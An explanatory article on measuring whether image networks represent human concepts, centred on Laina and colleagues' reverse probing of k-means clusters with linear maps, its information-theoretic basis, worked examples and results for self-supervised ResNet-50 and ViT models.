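# Attributing human concepts to neural network representations through cluster indices and linear maps

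## What does it mean to say that a network represents a concept?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "apple", through a long chain of arithmetic. Training on examples sets the millions of numbers in this arithmetic, so engineers can read every intermediate value and still not know what any of them has to do with apples. Interpretability research tries to work out what these values mean, and much of it is concept attribution, which means matching things inside a network with properties that people have words for.

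In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) proposed one way to attribute human concepts to a network's representations. They sorted images into groups according to the numbers a network computes for them, listed what each image shows, and fitted a simple formula that predicts the group from the list. If the formula predicts well, the network's groups follow distinctions that people also make. Whether this means the network represents those concepts depends on the definition of "represents", which researchers use in several senses.

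### One photograph, many numbers

A photograph of a red apple on a wooden table, at 224 by 224 pixels, consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. ResNet-50, an image classifier and a standard test case in this field, processes these numbers in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Late in the network, the photograph is represented by 1,024 numbers at each position in a 14 by 14 grid, and then by 2,048 numbers at each position in a 7 by 7 grid. The network averages over the 49 positions in the last grid, which leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph. The final layer uses these to compute a score for each possible category.

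A layer is made up of units, each of which outputs a number, called its activation, for a given input. The 2,048 activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which is also a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Photographs with similar activations lie close together in that space. Laina and colleagues use "representation" for the map f that takes an input x to its vector f(x).

In the broadest sense of the word, every layer of a network represents every input, which is true but not very interesting. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, points out that in this sense a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The claims worth testing are that a network represents particular concepts.

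### Concepts, attribute vectors and probes

A concept is a property that people can name, such as an object, a material, a scene, a colour or a speech sound. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *FICNN*, define it as an idea tied to properties that are meaningful to humans. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) gives textures, shapes and object parts as examples, but treats finding a common definition as a problem still to be solved. In practice, a concept is whatever somebody has labelled. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection with labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. They warn that a unit will score badly if it responds to something recognisable that is missing from the labels.

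An attribute vector records which concepts an image contains. If the list of concepts is (apple, car, red, green, wood, snow), a photograph of a red apple on wood gets (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Filling in hundreds of entries by hand for every image in a large collection would cost too much, so Laina and colleagues fill them in automatically with expert models, which are separately trained classifiers. The vector records only whether each concept is present, so a red apple on a green cloth and a green apple on a red cloth get the same vector.

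The tool that connects activations with concepts is usually a linear map, which multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A forward probe predicts a concept from activations. For "red" it could be

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈a₂₀₄₈ + b,

where the a's are the activations of one photograph, and a positive score means "contains red". Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled images and test them on others, while the network itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers, since they take a reading without changing the thing they measure. The comparison flatters the probe a little. A thermometer comes calibrated, whereas Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that a probe's accuracy depends on the kind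 of probe and on the data used to fit it as well as on the network.

A reverse probe is also linear but runs the other way: it takes the attribute vector and predicts which cluster the image falls into.

### Clusters

The clusters come from k-means, a standard algorithm that starts with K points in activation space, called centres. It assigns each image's vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until little changes. Each image then has a cluster index, or code, which is a number from 1 to K. The final centres are called the codebook, and replacing a vector with the index of its nearest centre is called quantisation.

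Quantisation replaces 2,048 numbers with a single cluster index, which discards nearly all the information in them. The indices still record which images the network places near each other. The clustering algorithm is not given concept labels, so any agreement between clusters and concepts comes from the activations. However, the experimenter chooses the number of clusters, K, which Laina and colleagues set to 1,000 in their main experiments.

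### Entropy and mutual information

To measure how far clusters and concepts agree, Laina and colleagues borrow two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because it always lands heads, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

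Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. Suppose 100 photographs fall into two clusters of 50, and 50 of the photographs contain red. Cluster 1 holds 45 of the red ones and 5 of the others. Before anyone mentions colour, guessing a photograph's cluster is like calling a fair coin, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once you know that the photograph contains red, cluster 1 has a probability of 0.9 and the uncertainty drops to 0.47 bits. (It drops just as far if you learn that the photograph contains no red.) Writing C for the cluster and R for the presence of red,

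I(C; R) = H(C) − H(C | R) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The answer would be 0 if the red photographs were split evenly between the clusters, and 1 bit if they were all in one cluster. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

Using mutual information directly on a network is a problem because a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that a layer can never contain more information about a concept than the raw input does. Alain and Bengio give the example of a classifier that looks for lions in pictures of the savannah. Whether a picture contains a lion is at most one bit of information, which the pixels already contain. When they fitted probes to a trained ResNet-50 to predict an image's category, the error was 99 per cent on the raw pixels and fell almost steadily with depth, to 31 per cent at the last layer they measured. The later layers put information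 that was already in the pixels into a form that a linear map could use.

A useful measure has to restrict the mapping between activations and concepts. A forward probe does this by being linear. Reverse probing applies two restrictions: it groups the activations into K clusters, and it allows only a linear map from concepts to clusters.

### Readable, organising, used

"This layer represents red" can mean that red is readable, in the sense that a simple probe can tell from the layer's activations which images contain red. This is a weak requirement, because a layer can meet it without having learned anything about the concept. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent.

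Saying that a network represents red can also mean that red organises its activations, so that whether an image contains red largely explains which other images have nearby activations. *DirectProbe* (2021), a study of language representations, argues for examining this structure directly through clustering, because the results of classifier probes depend on incidental choices such as how the classifier is initialised.

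A feature can be readable from a network's activations without organising them, and the reverse is also possible. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two independent features of its input: an easy one, which is a linear function of the input, and a hard one, which is highly nonlinear. The network got both right on every test example. In the layer just before the output, where both features could be read out linearly in the same way, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one around 5 per cent. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) defines variance explained as the share of the total variation in the activation vectors that the feature's value accounts for by itself. When plotted along their main directions of variation, the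 activations formed clear groups by the easy feature and showed little trace of the hard one. K-means with a small K would very probably have missed the hard feature, even though the network computed it.

In the opposite case, a network's representations might form four tight clusters at the corners of a square: red squares top left, blue squares bottom left, blue circles top right and red circles bottom right. No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour fails. Laina and colleagues use an example of this type, in which the colour probe does no better than chance. Yet each cluster can be described by colour and shape together.

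When someone says a network represents red, most people probably take it to mean that the network uses information about red to produce its output. Researchers can test this by changing the activations that carry the information and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes this test in its definition of representation. To represent a property, activations must correlate with it, removing the information must hurt the network's performance, and inserting it where it doesn't belong must make the network more likely to mistake the input for one that has the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces such criteria to the philosopher Harding. It argues that a test for representation doesn't need the criterion about mistakes, but it doesn't dispute that the network must use the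 information.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give an example of good evidence that a network uses a representation. They edited a network's activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" applied to the lawyer instead of the doctor. The network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

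A network does not necessarily represent a concept just because the concept can be read from one of its layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that a layer may carry information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Belinkov reports that Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated this directly. They trained language models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied and so could not help with the task, yet probes could still recover the property.

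Baker and colleagues similarly divide the literature by whether it treats representations as information, as usable or as used, and they say that linear decoding cannot establish use. They put both linear decoding and comparisons of similarity structure under "usable". That category is too coarse for cluster-based methods, because the hard feature in Lampinen's network can be decoded linearly but would likely fail a clustering test.

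Most methods of concept attribution test whether a concept can be read from the activations, as forward probes do, or whether it organises them, as reverse probes do. Neither kind of probe involves an intervention.

### What a concept can attach to

The smallest part of a network that might represent a concept is a single unit. Bau and colleagues show a unit in a scene-recognition network that responds to table lamps, and one in an object-recognition network that responds to bicycle wheels.

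A direction in activation space is more general because it can draw on many units. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own vector, and the activations are the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. In the toy example of McCoy and colleagues, "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) relies on the same idea to compute how strongly each concept is present in an image from its activations. A plain sum has the same weakness as the attribute vector, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have identical sums.

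The concepts matched to a network's units depend partly on which directions in activation space are chosen as axes. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of a layer of 256 units, and the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80 per cent. A rotation mixes the units but loses no information, and a network adjusted to undo it gives exactly the same outputs. A network can therefore perform equally well without those matches between units and concepts.

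Clusters do not have this particular problem, because rotation preserves all distances between points and the same grouping fits equally well afterwards. Attaching a concept to a cluster is a claim about a set of inputs, for example that these images are grouped together and most of them show red apples. It does not specify which units or directions put them there.

Finally, a concept can be attributed to a whole layer. If a forward probe reads every unit, its accuracy describes the layer as a whole and does not show where in the layer the information is.

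### How the prediction came to run backwards

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to image networks in 2016, mainly to track how the categories become easier to separate from layer to layer. Around the same time, other researchers were naming single units by what they respond to. Zhou and colleagues had asked people to judge this for the units of a scene classifier, and in 2017 Bau and colleagues automated the naming with their labelled images.

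In a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, Laina and colleagues set out to compare whole representations, particularly those of networks trained without labels. Separate forward probes gave them no common score, because deciding whether an image contains red is a different kind of task from deciding which of several hundred scenes it shows, and an average of the two accuracies doesn't mean much. Separate probes also miss combinations. A network may have a group for red apples without having one for red things in general or apples in general. One could fit a probe for every combination, but 1,000 concepts already form 499,500 pairs, and most combinations appear in too few images to support a probe. Predicting the cluster from the full attribute vector addresses both problems, because a single model uses all the concepts together to predict one thing.

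## How is a linear map from concepts to cluster indices fitted, and what does its score measure?

Fitting a reverse probe requires the network's activation vector, a cluster index and an attribute vector for each image in a large collection. The network computes the activations only once, and the rest is ordinary statistics on stored numbers. The score has a definite meaning in bits, although the figures that Laina and colleagues published are almost certainly a slightly different quantity from the one they derived.

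### The procedure

Laina and colleagues run each photograph in ImageNet's training set through a network and store one activation vector for it. The training set has about 1.28 million photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories. For ResNet-50, the vector consists of the 2,048 averages just before the final layer. For a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, it consists of the 768 activations at one extra position that represents the whole image.

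They then standardise the activations by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. K-means works with distances, so without this step a unit whose activations range from 0 to 50 would count for far more than one whose activations range from 0 to 0.5. Standardising each unit separately, as is usual, makes the clusters depend partly on which directions serve as the axes, although k-means by itself doesn't depend on them.

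They then run k-means with K = 1,000 five times, for 100 steps each, and keep the best run, normally the one with the smallest total squared distance between vectors and their centres. They repeat this procedure to get five clusterings, fit a probe to each, and report the average score.

The expert models produce the attribute vectors. Even a segmentation model that marks which pixels show grass contributes only a single 1 for "grass". The vector has about 2,300 entries, including ImageNet's categories.

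Laina and colleagues then set aside 20 per cent of the photographs for testing, taking the same share from each cluster, and a fifth of the remainder for validation. That leaves roughly 820,000 photographs for fitting and 256,000 for the final test. Because the clustering happens before the split, the test photographs have some influence on the cluster centres, but none on the map from concepts to clusters, which is what the test evaluates.

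The map itself is a softmax classifier. For each cluster k it computes a score from the attribute vector y = (y₁, …, y_M):

sₖ = bₖ + Wₖ₁y₁ + Wₖ₂y₂ + … + Wₖ_M y_M

Since the y's are zeros and ones, a cluster's score is just its constant b plus its weights for the concepts that are present. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

q(k | y) = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K))

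With 2,300 concepts and 1,000 clusters, the linear map has about 2.3 million weights. Fitting adjusts them to give the photographs' actual clusters high probabilities, by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average over photographs of −log₂ q(actual cluster | y). A photograph adds 1 bit to the total before averaging if its actual cluster gets a probability of 0.5, 2 bits if it gets 0.25, and about 10 bits if it gets 0.001.

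Stochastic gradient descent fits the map using 512 photographs at a time, shifting all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy on those photographs. It goes through the data up to 100 times, with smaller shifts after passes 60 and 80. A small penalty on the squared weights discourages extreme values. One pass takes about two seconds on a single graphics card. A standard forward probe on ImageNet is much slower to fit because researchers usually run the images through the network repeatedly during fitting.

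### From cross-entropy to mutual information

Write C for a photograph's cluster index, which Laina and colleagues write as f_K(x). The quantity they want is the mutual information between the cluster and the attribute vector:

I(C; y) = H(C) − H(C | y)

Computing the entropy of the clusters, H(C), only requires counting the photographs in each one. If all 1,000 clusters are the same size, H(C) is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, and no score can be higher than that.

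The conditional entropy H(C | y) is the uncertainty that remains about the cluster once you know the concepts. Computing it exactly would take the true probability p of every cluster for every attribute vector. Counting won't provide these probabilities, because with 2,300 concepts most attribute vectors that occur at all probably occur only once. Laina and colleagues use the probabilities q from the linear map instead. Replacing p with q can only make the uncertainty look larger:

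cross-entropy − H(C | y) = average of log₂(p/q) ≥ 0

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from p. It can't be negative, because it is minus the average of log₂(q/p), and that average is at most 0. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of log₂(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. The average of q/p, weighted by p, is the sum of the q's, which is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0.

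Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(C) therefore gives a number that is never too high:

H(C) − cross-entropy ≤ I(C; y)

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) credits this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003) and notes that it is practical when the entropy of the predicted variable is known. Here, that entropy can be computed by counting how often each cluster index occurs. The estimate falls below the true value by the average divergence between p and q, a result also given in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023), so the gap shrinks as the map fits better.

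The inequality holds for any q fixed without using the evaluation data. A map with millions of weights can partly memorise which cluster goes with which unusual combination of concepts in its training photographs, so an estimate made on those photographs can be too high. Laina and colleagues therefore compute the cross-entropy on held-out photographs.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, raise two difficulties with estimates of this kind. First, if both entropies are estimates that err upwards, their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. Strictly, this applies to reverse probing too, because H(C) is estimated from a sample. But a million photographs determine the entropy of 1,000 clusters to within about a thousandth of a bit, so the bound holds in practice. Second, McAllester and Stratos prove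 that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from limited data without making assumptions about the data. The bound guaranteed from N samples can hardly exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 43 bits for 256,000 samples. This limit would be a serious obstacle to measuring hundreds of bits between raw activations and concepts, but after quantisation the mutual information is at most 10 bits.

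### Why not allow any predictor?

The network computes f(x) from the image x and nothing else, so by the data processing inequality the raw image would win any contest over mutual information alone. Quantising discards more still. McAllester and Stratos prove that the information between two continuous variables is the highest value obtainable by sorting each into bins, so no particular set of bins can exceed it. Together:

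H(C) − cross-entropy ≤ I(C; y) ≤ I(f(x); y) ≤ I(x; y)

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of how much information a restricted predictor can use. Its example is encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain full information about the opponent's plans in Shannon's sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else.

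Xu and colleagues therefore fix in advance a set V of permitted predictors. The V-entropy of Y given X, written H_V(Y | X), is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the data can create usable information, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues argue that learned features make more information about image labels usable in the same way. They also show that the R² of linear regression, the share of variance explained, is proportional to usable information for a suitable choice of V.

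To apply this scheme to a reverse probe, let V be the set of linear softmax maps from attribute vectors to clusters. With all weights at zero, the constants b can reproduce the cluster frequencies, so H_V(C | ∅) equals H(C). The best score a linear reverse probe can reach is therefore I_V(y → C), the linearly usable information that concepts provide about clusters. A larger V could raise this limit, but not above I(C; y).

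The direction of prediction matters. Xu and colleagues point to functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert, so prediction works in only one direction. The earlier example with red squares, blue squares, blue circles and red circles at the corners of a square is a small case of this. The linearly usable information from position to colour is zero, but from colour and shape to cluster it is 2 bits, the maximum possible.

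Running the probe backwards also changes the purpose of the linear restriction. In a forward probe, the restriction stops the probe from doing the network's work, since a sufficiently powerful probe on raw pixels would be another image classifier. A reverse probe never takes pixels or activations as input, so even an unrestricted one couldn't do this. Quantisation prevents raw pixels from scoring well here. K-means on raw pixels would presumably group photographs by overall brightness and colour layout, and a list of objects and materials predicts such groups badly. Laina and colleagues say they make the map linear to further reduce the risk of overfitting. Linearity also gives each concept one readable weight per cluster. The score therefore measures how well a simple formula over human concepts describes the network's groups, not how easily a later layer could extract concepts from the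 activations.

### A worked example with four clusters

Suppose a network sorts pictures of shapes into four clusters of equal size: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The entropy of the clusters is 2 bits. The attribute vector has two entries, "red" and "square", so a blue circle gets (0, 0). One linear map that works is:

- red squares: 10 × red + 10 × square
- red circles: 10 × red + 5
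- blue squares: 10 × square + 5
- blue circles: 10

For a red square, the four scores are 20, 15, 15 and 10, and the softmax gives the right cluster a probability of 0.987. By symmetry, the right cluster gets the same probability for the other three kinds. The cross-entropy is 0.02 bits, so the score is 1.98 bits. Doubling all the weights and constants raises the score to 1.9999 bits, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to 2 bits.

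Now suppose the expert models make mistakes. Each of the two labels is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. The network and its clusters are exactly as before. If the vector says "red", the shape is red with a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour. The same goes for the shape. So

I(C; y) = 2 − 2 × 0.47 = 1.06 bits,

and the best guess is right when both labels are right, in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases. A linear map can reach this value exactly. It needs smaller weights, 4.4 in place of 10 and 2.2 in place of 5, so that the four clusters get probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Nearly half the score has gone, and none of the loss has anything to do with the network.

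The score depends on the size of the weights as well as their pattern. If the original weights of 10 were used with the faulty labels, each picture's most probable cluster would not change, and accuracy would still be 81 per cent. But the map would assign a high probability to the wrong cluster in each mistake, and the score would drop to 0.54 bits. With the doubled weights it would be −0.89 bits, which is worse than ignoring the concepts. The labels carry 1.06 bits of information in every case, and the score falls short of that by the gap between p and q.

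### Which combinations a linear map can detect

With the same perfect labels, the network could instead form only two clusters, where cluster A holds the red squares and blue circles, and cluster B holds the red circles and blue squares. The cluster index then has 1 bit of entropy. Colour and shape together determine the cluster, so the mutual information between the concepts and the cluster index is also 1 bit, but the linear map recovers none of it.

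With two clusters, only the difference between their scores matters:

d = b + u × red + v × square

For red squares d is b + u + v, and for blue circles it is b, so over cluster A it averages b + (u + v)/2. For red circles it is b + u and for blue squares b + v, which gives the same average over cluster B. No choice of weights can raise the score for one cluster's pictures without raising it equally for the other's. The lowest cross-entropy comes from setting all the weights to zero and giving every picture a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit and leaves a score of 0. (A linear rule could sort three of the four kinds of picture correctly. It would have to be wrong about the remaining kind, though, and that would add more to the cross-entropy than the other three save.)

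Whether a linear map can describe a cluster depends on the other clusters as well as on what the cluster contains. If the mixed cluster A stays as it is but B is split into one cluster for red circles and another for blue squares, the entropy of the cluster index becomes 1.5 bits, and a linear map recovers nearly all of it. The scores could be a constant 5 for A, 10 × red − 10 × square for the red circles, and 10 × square − 10 × red for the blue squares.

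Each attribute vector can be treated as a point, with "red" on one axis and "square" on the other. In general, a linear softmax map makes a given cluster the most probable one in a single convex region, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. The point halfway between red squares and blue circles is also halfway between red circles and blue squares. If cluster A contains one of these pairs and cluster B the other, the midpoint would have to belong to both clusters, which is impossible. Splitting B into two clusters, one for each of its combinations, removes the conflict because the midpoint then belongs only to A.

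A linear map can pick out a cluster of things that are red and square, red or square, red but not square, or that have at least three of five listed properties. The red-apple cluster that Laina and colleagues use as motivation is an easy case, since positive weights for "red" and "apple" give red apples a higher score than red cars or green apples. But the map can't separate things with both or neither of two properties from things with exactly one, because it can't make one concept's effect depend on which others are present. The presence of red multiplies the odds between any two clusters by a fixed factor, whatever else is in the picture.

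An experimenter can fix this by adding an entry for "red and square" to the attribute vector, which lets the linear map recover the full bit for A and B, but only if they already suspect that the combination matters. A more general check is to fit a more flexible model to the same attribute vectors and see whether the score rises. With 1,000 clusters, a perfect crosswise split between two of them is probably rare, but milder versions would lower the score, and an experimenter couldn't detect them from the score alone. Restricting the map to be linear can also make forward probes less accurate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, in several languages. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar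 and Ortega, 2026) makes the related point that two networks' representations may differ when compared using a rigid predictor but be identical when compared using a more flexible one.

### NMI, AMI, accuracy and mean average precision

Laina and colleagues report four scores, none of them in bits. Each score compares the probe's output on held-out photographs with the k-means clusters.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the most probable cluster is the actual one. It doesn't measure how confident the map was or how bad the mistake was.

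Normalised mutual information (NMI) compares two ways of sorting the same items. Write P for the predicted cluster and C for the actual one. Then

NMI = I(P; C) / mean of H(P) and H(C).

Normalized mutual information runs from 0 to 1, and Laina and colleagues multiply it by 100. Its versions differ in the kind of mean used to normalize it. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, the function *sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score* uses the arithmetic mean by default and does not adjust for chance.

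That matters when there are many clusters. Sort photographs at random into 1,000 groups, then do it again, and a table of the first sorting against the second will have a million cells, most of them empty or with a single photograph. It will look as though the two sortings share information, because random clumps in a sparse table are hard to tell from a pattern. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, examine how to normalise such measures and correct them for chance. The adjusted version (AMI) subtracts the mutual information E that one would expect from random sortings with the same group sizes:

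AMI = (I(P; C) − E) / (mean of H(P) and H(C) − E)

Random agreement now scores 0 on average, and perfect agreement still scores 1.

Laina and colleagues report mean average precision (mAP) without defining it. Under the usual definition, all held-out photographs are ranked for each cluster by the probability the map gives them of belonging to it. Each photograph that does belong gets a score, which is the share of photographs up to and including its rank that belong to the cluster. The average of these scores is the cluster's average precision. If a cluster has three photographs, ranked 1st, 2nd and 5th, their scores are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. The mAP is the mean over all clusters, so it gives small clusters the same weight as large ones, whereas top-1 accuracy depends more on the large ones.

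The shape examples show how the measures can disagree. These are values for a very large sample, where chance agreement is negligible and AMI equals NMI:

| Clusters and labels | Information in the labels (bits) | H(C) − cross-entropy (bits) | Top-1 accuracy | NMI of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, perfect labels | 2 | 2 | 100% | 1 |
| Four clusters, 10% label errors | 1.06 | 1.06 | 81% | 0.53 |
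| The same, with weights that are too large | 1.06 | 0.54 | 81% | 0.53 |
| Two crosswise clusters | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Three clusters, B split | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 1 |

### Which score did Laina and colleagues compute?

The overconfident map in the table scores 0.54 of a possible 2 bits by the cross-entropy formula, or 0.27 after dividing by H(C), but its NMI is 0.53. The published figures therefore depend on which calculation was used. The main text of the paper derives the score from the cross-entropy and reports a normalised value for convenience. The appendix refers to NMI, AMI and accuracy "for the predictions of the reverse linear probe", which suggests that the scores were calculated by comparing predicted clusters with actual ones.

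The code would settle this, but a copy of the official repository, *Quantized Reverse Probing*, from November 2025 contains only a notice that code, models and data are coming soon.

The published numbers themselves are good evidence, though. If NMI and AMI come from the same table of predicted against actual clusters, the definitions imply that

(NMI − AMI) / (1 − AMI) = E / mean of H(P) and H(C).

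The right-hand side is the NMI one would expect from chance alone. It depends on the number of photographs and the sizes of the clusters, and hardly at all on how good the network is. For 256,000 test photographs and 1,000 clusters of equal size, it works out at about 0.22. In the main results of Laina and colleagues, the left-hand side stays between about 0.17 and 0.21, although the NMI itself ranges from around 50 to 94. They also fitted a linear map from the other concepts to ImageNet's own categories, which are nearly equal in size, and reported an NMI of 64.2 and an AMI of 54.2. That gives 0.218. An NMI calculated from the cross-entropy would have no reason to follow this pattern. So the published NMI is almost certainly the mutual information between predicted and actual clusters. (The appendix also plots an "empirically estimated" mutual information, for which they may have used the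 cross-entropy formula.)

This doesn't undermine the theory much. The predicted cluster P is a function of the attribute vector y, so by the data processing inequality I(P; C) can't exceed I(C; y) either. With enough data, the estimate of I(P; C) is therefore a lower bound on I(C; y) too. But with a table this sparse, the estimate is too high. A probe that guessed at random among all 1,000 clusters would have an NMI of about 0.2, so the AMI is the safer score to use.

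### Reading the weights

The fitted weights show which concepts mark which cluster, with some qualifications. One is that only differences in weight between clusters matter. Adding 3 to the weight of "red" in every cluster changes every cluster's score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The penalty on squared weights removes this ambiguity by selecting the smallest weights that give the same probabilities, which average zero across clusters for each concept. A positive weight for "red" then means that red counts more towards this cluster than towards the average cluster, and the concepts with the largest positive weights roughly describe the cluster.

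The difference between two clusters' scores is easier to interpret. In the map for the four shape clusters, subtracting the score for red circles from the score for red squares gives 10 × square − 5. The weight for "red" cancels because both clusters are red, leaving "square" as the concept that distinguishes them.

Laina and colleagues mainly use the weights to find what distinguishes similar clusters. They fit one probe with ImageNet's categories alone and look for pairs of clusters that it often confuses. Then they add a group of concepts, such as scenes or materials, fit a second probe, and pick out the pairs that it confuses much less often. For each pair, they display the concepts whose weights differ most. For example, two clusters that both consist of French horns differ in whether there is a person in the picture. They also look at the photographs, which is sensible because the expert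 models make mistakes.

A concept's weight depends on which other concepts are on the list. If "apple" and "fruit" always occur together in the data, a weight of 4 on "apple" and 0 on "fruit" gives the same predictions as 2 on each, but the penalty on squared weights is smaller for 2 and 2. Adding a synonym to the list can therefore halve a concept's weight even though the clusters haven't changed. If the list contains "person", "human hand" and "human face", the probe will spread the evidence for people over several entries. A rare concept can also have a large weight in some cluster while contributing almost nothing to the overall score, because so few photographs contain it. Measuring a concept's contribution requires fitting the probe with and without it and comparing the scores.

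## What did the method find in image networks trained without labels?

Laina and colleagues fitted reverse probes to more than two dozen self-supervised networks, which learn from photographs without labels. In a typical training scheme, researchers crop and recolour each photograph in two ways and adjust the network until both versions get similar activation vectors. The network never receives category names such as "apple", so any match between its clusters and human concepts comes from the photographs and the training scheme. The results describe networks from 2021 or earlier.

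### The networks and the concepts

Most of the networks are ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. MoCo and SimCLR use contrastive training, which pulls together the vectors of two versions of the same photograph and pushes apart the vectors of different photographs. BYOL and DINO don't push vectors apart, so they need other ways to stop the network from giving every photograph the same vector. SeLa, DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV sort the photographs into clusters during training and train the network to predict each photograph's cluster. PCL combines contrastive training with clustering. OBoW trains the network to predict which of a set of local visual patterns appear in a photograph.

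ImageNet itself supplies 1,000 of the concepts in the attribute vectors, since every photograph comes with one human-assigned category. The other 1,343 come almost entirely from expert models:

| Group | Concepts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 600 object categories | Faster R-CNN, trained on Open Images |
| Objects | 91 countable things, such as dogs and bicycles | DeepLab-v2, trained on MS COCO |
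| Scenes | 365 types of place | ResNet-50, trained on Places-365 |
| Scenes | 102 scene attributes, such as "enclosed" | Wide ResNet-18, trained on SUN Attribute |
| Materials | 91 kinds of background, such as snow and grass | DeepLab-v2, trained on MS COCO |
| Materials | 23 materials | Deep Encoding Network, trained on MINC |
| Textures | 47 textures, such as "bubbly" | Deep Encoding Network, trained on DTD |
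| Textures | 11 colours | Quantised colours, no expert model |
| Other | Whether the photograph contains text | CRAFT, a text detector |
| Other | 3 sentiments | VGG-19, trained on images from Twitter |
| Other | 9 photographic styles | CLIP, a network trained on images with captions |

The experts differ in how many labels they can give a photograph. The object detector reports every object it finds with a confidence above 0.5, however many there are. The texture classifier gives each photograph exactly one texture, even if the photograph shows several textures or no notable one.

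### Scores and linear accuracy

Researchers usually rank self-supervised networks by linear accuracy, which is the accuracy of a forward probe that predicts ImageNet's 1,000 categories from the final-layer activations. Laina and colleagues compared their own scores with the linear accuracies reported in the papers that introduced each network.

| Network | Epochs | Linear accuracy (%) | NMI | AMI | Reverse probe's top-1 accuracy (%) |
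|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ResNet-50* | | | | | |
| MoCo-v1 | 200 | 60.60 | 55.94 | 44.39 | 34.36 |
| PCL-v2 | 200 | 67.60 | 68.89 | 62.13 | 53.72 |
| OBoW | 200 | 73.80 | 71.50 | 64.09 | 57.25 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 400 | 74.32 | 70.85 | 64.01 | 58.91 |
| SwAV | 800 | 75.30 | 68.79 | 61.19 | 55.73 |
| DINO | 800 | 75.30 | 68.73 | 61.18 | 55.33 |
| MoCo-v3 | 1,000 | 74.60 | 71.45 | 64.49 | 59.58 |
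| Supervised | | | 83.20 | 78.82 | 76.16 |
| *Vision transformer (ViT-B)* | | | | | |
| MoCo-v3 | 300 | 76.70 | 79.06 | 73.67 | 70.51 |
| DINO | 800 | 78.20 | 81.46 | 76.70 | 72.95 |
| Supervised | | | 94.36 | 93.13 | 92.02 |

The NMI varies very little between the five clusterings of each network, with a standard deviation of at most 0.14. The ranking also stays roughly the same with other values of K and on two other photo collections.

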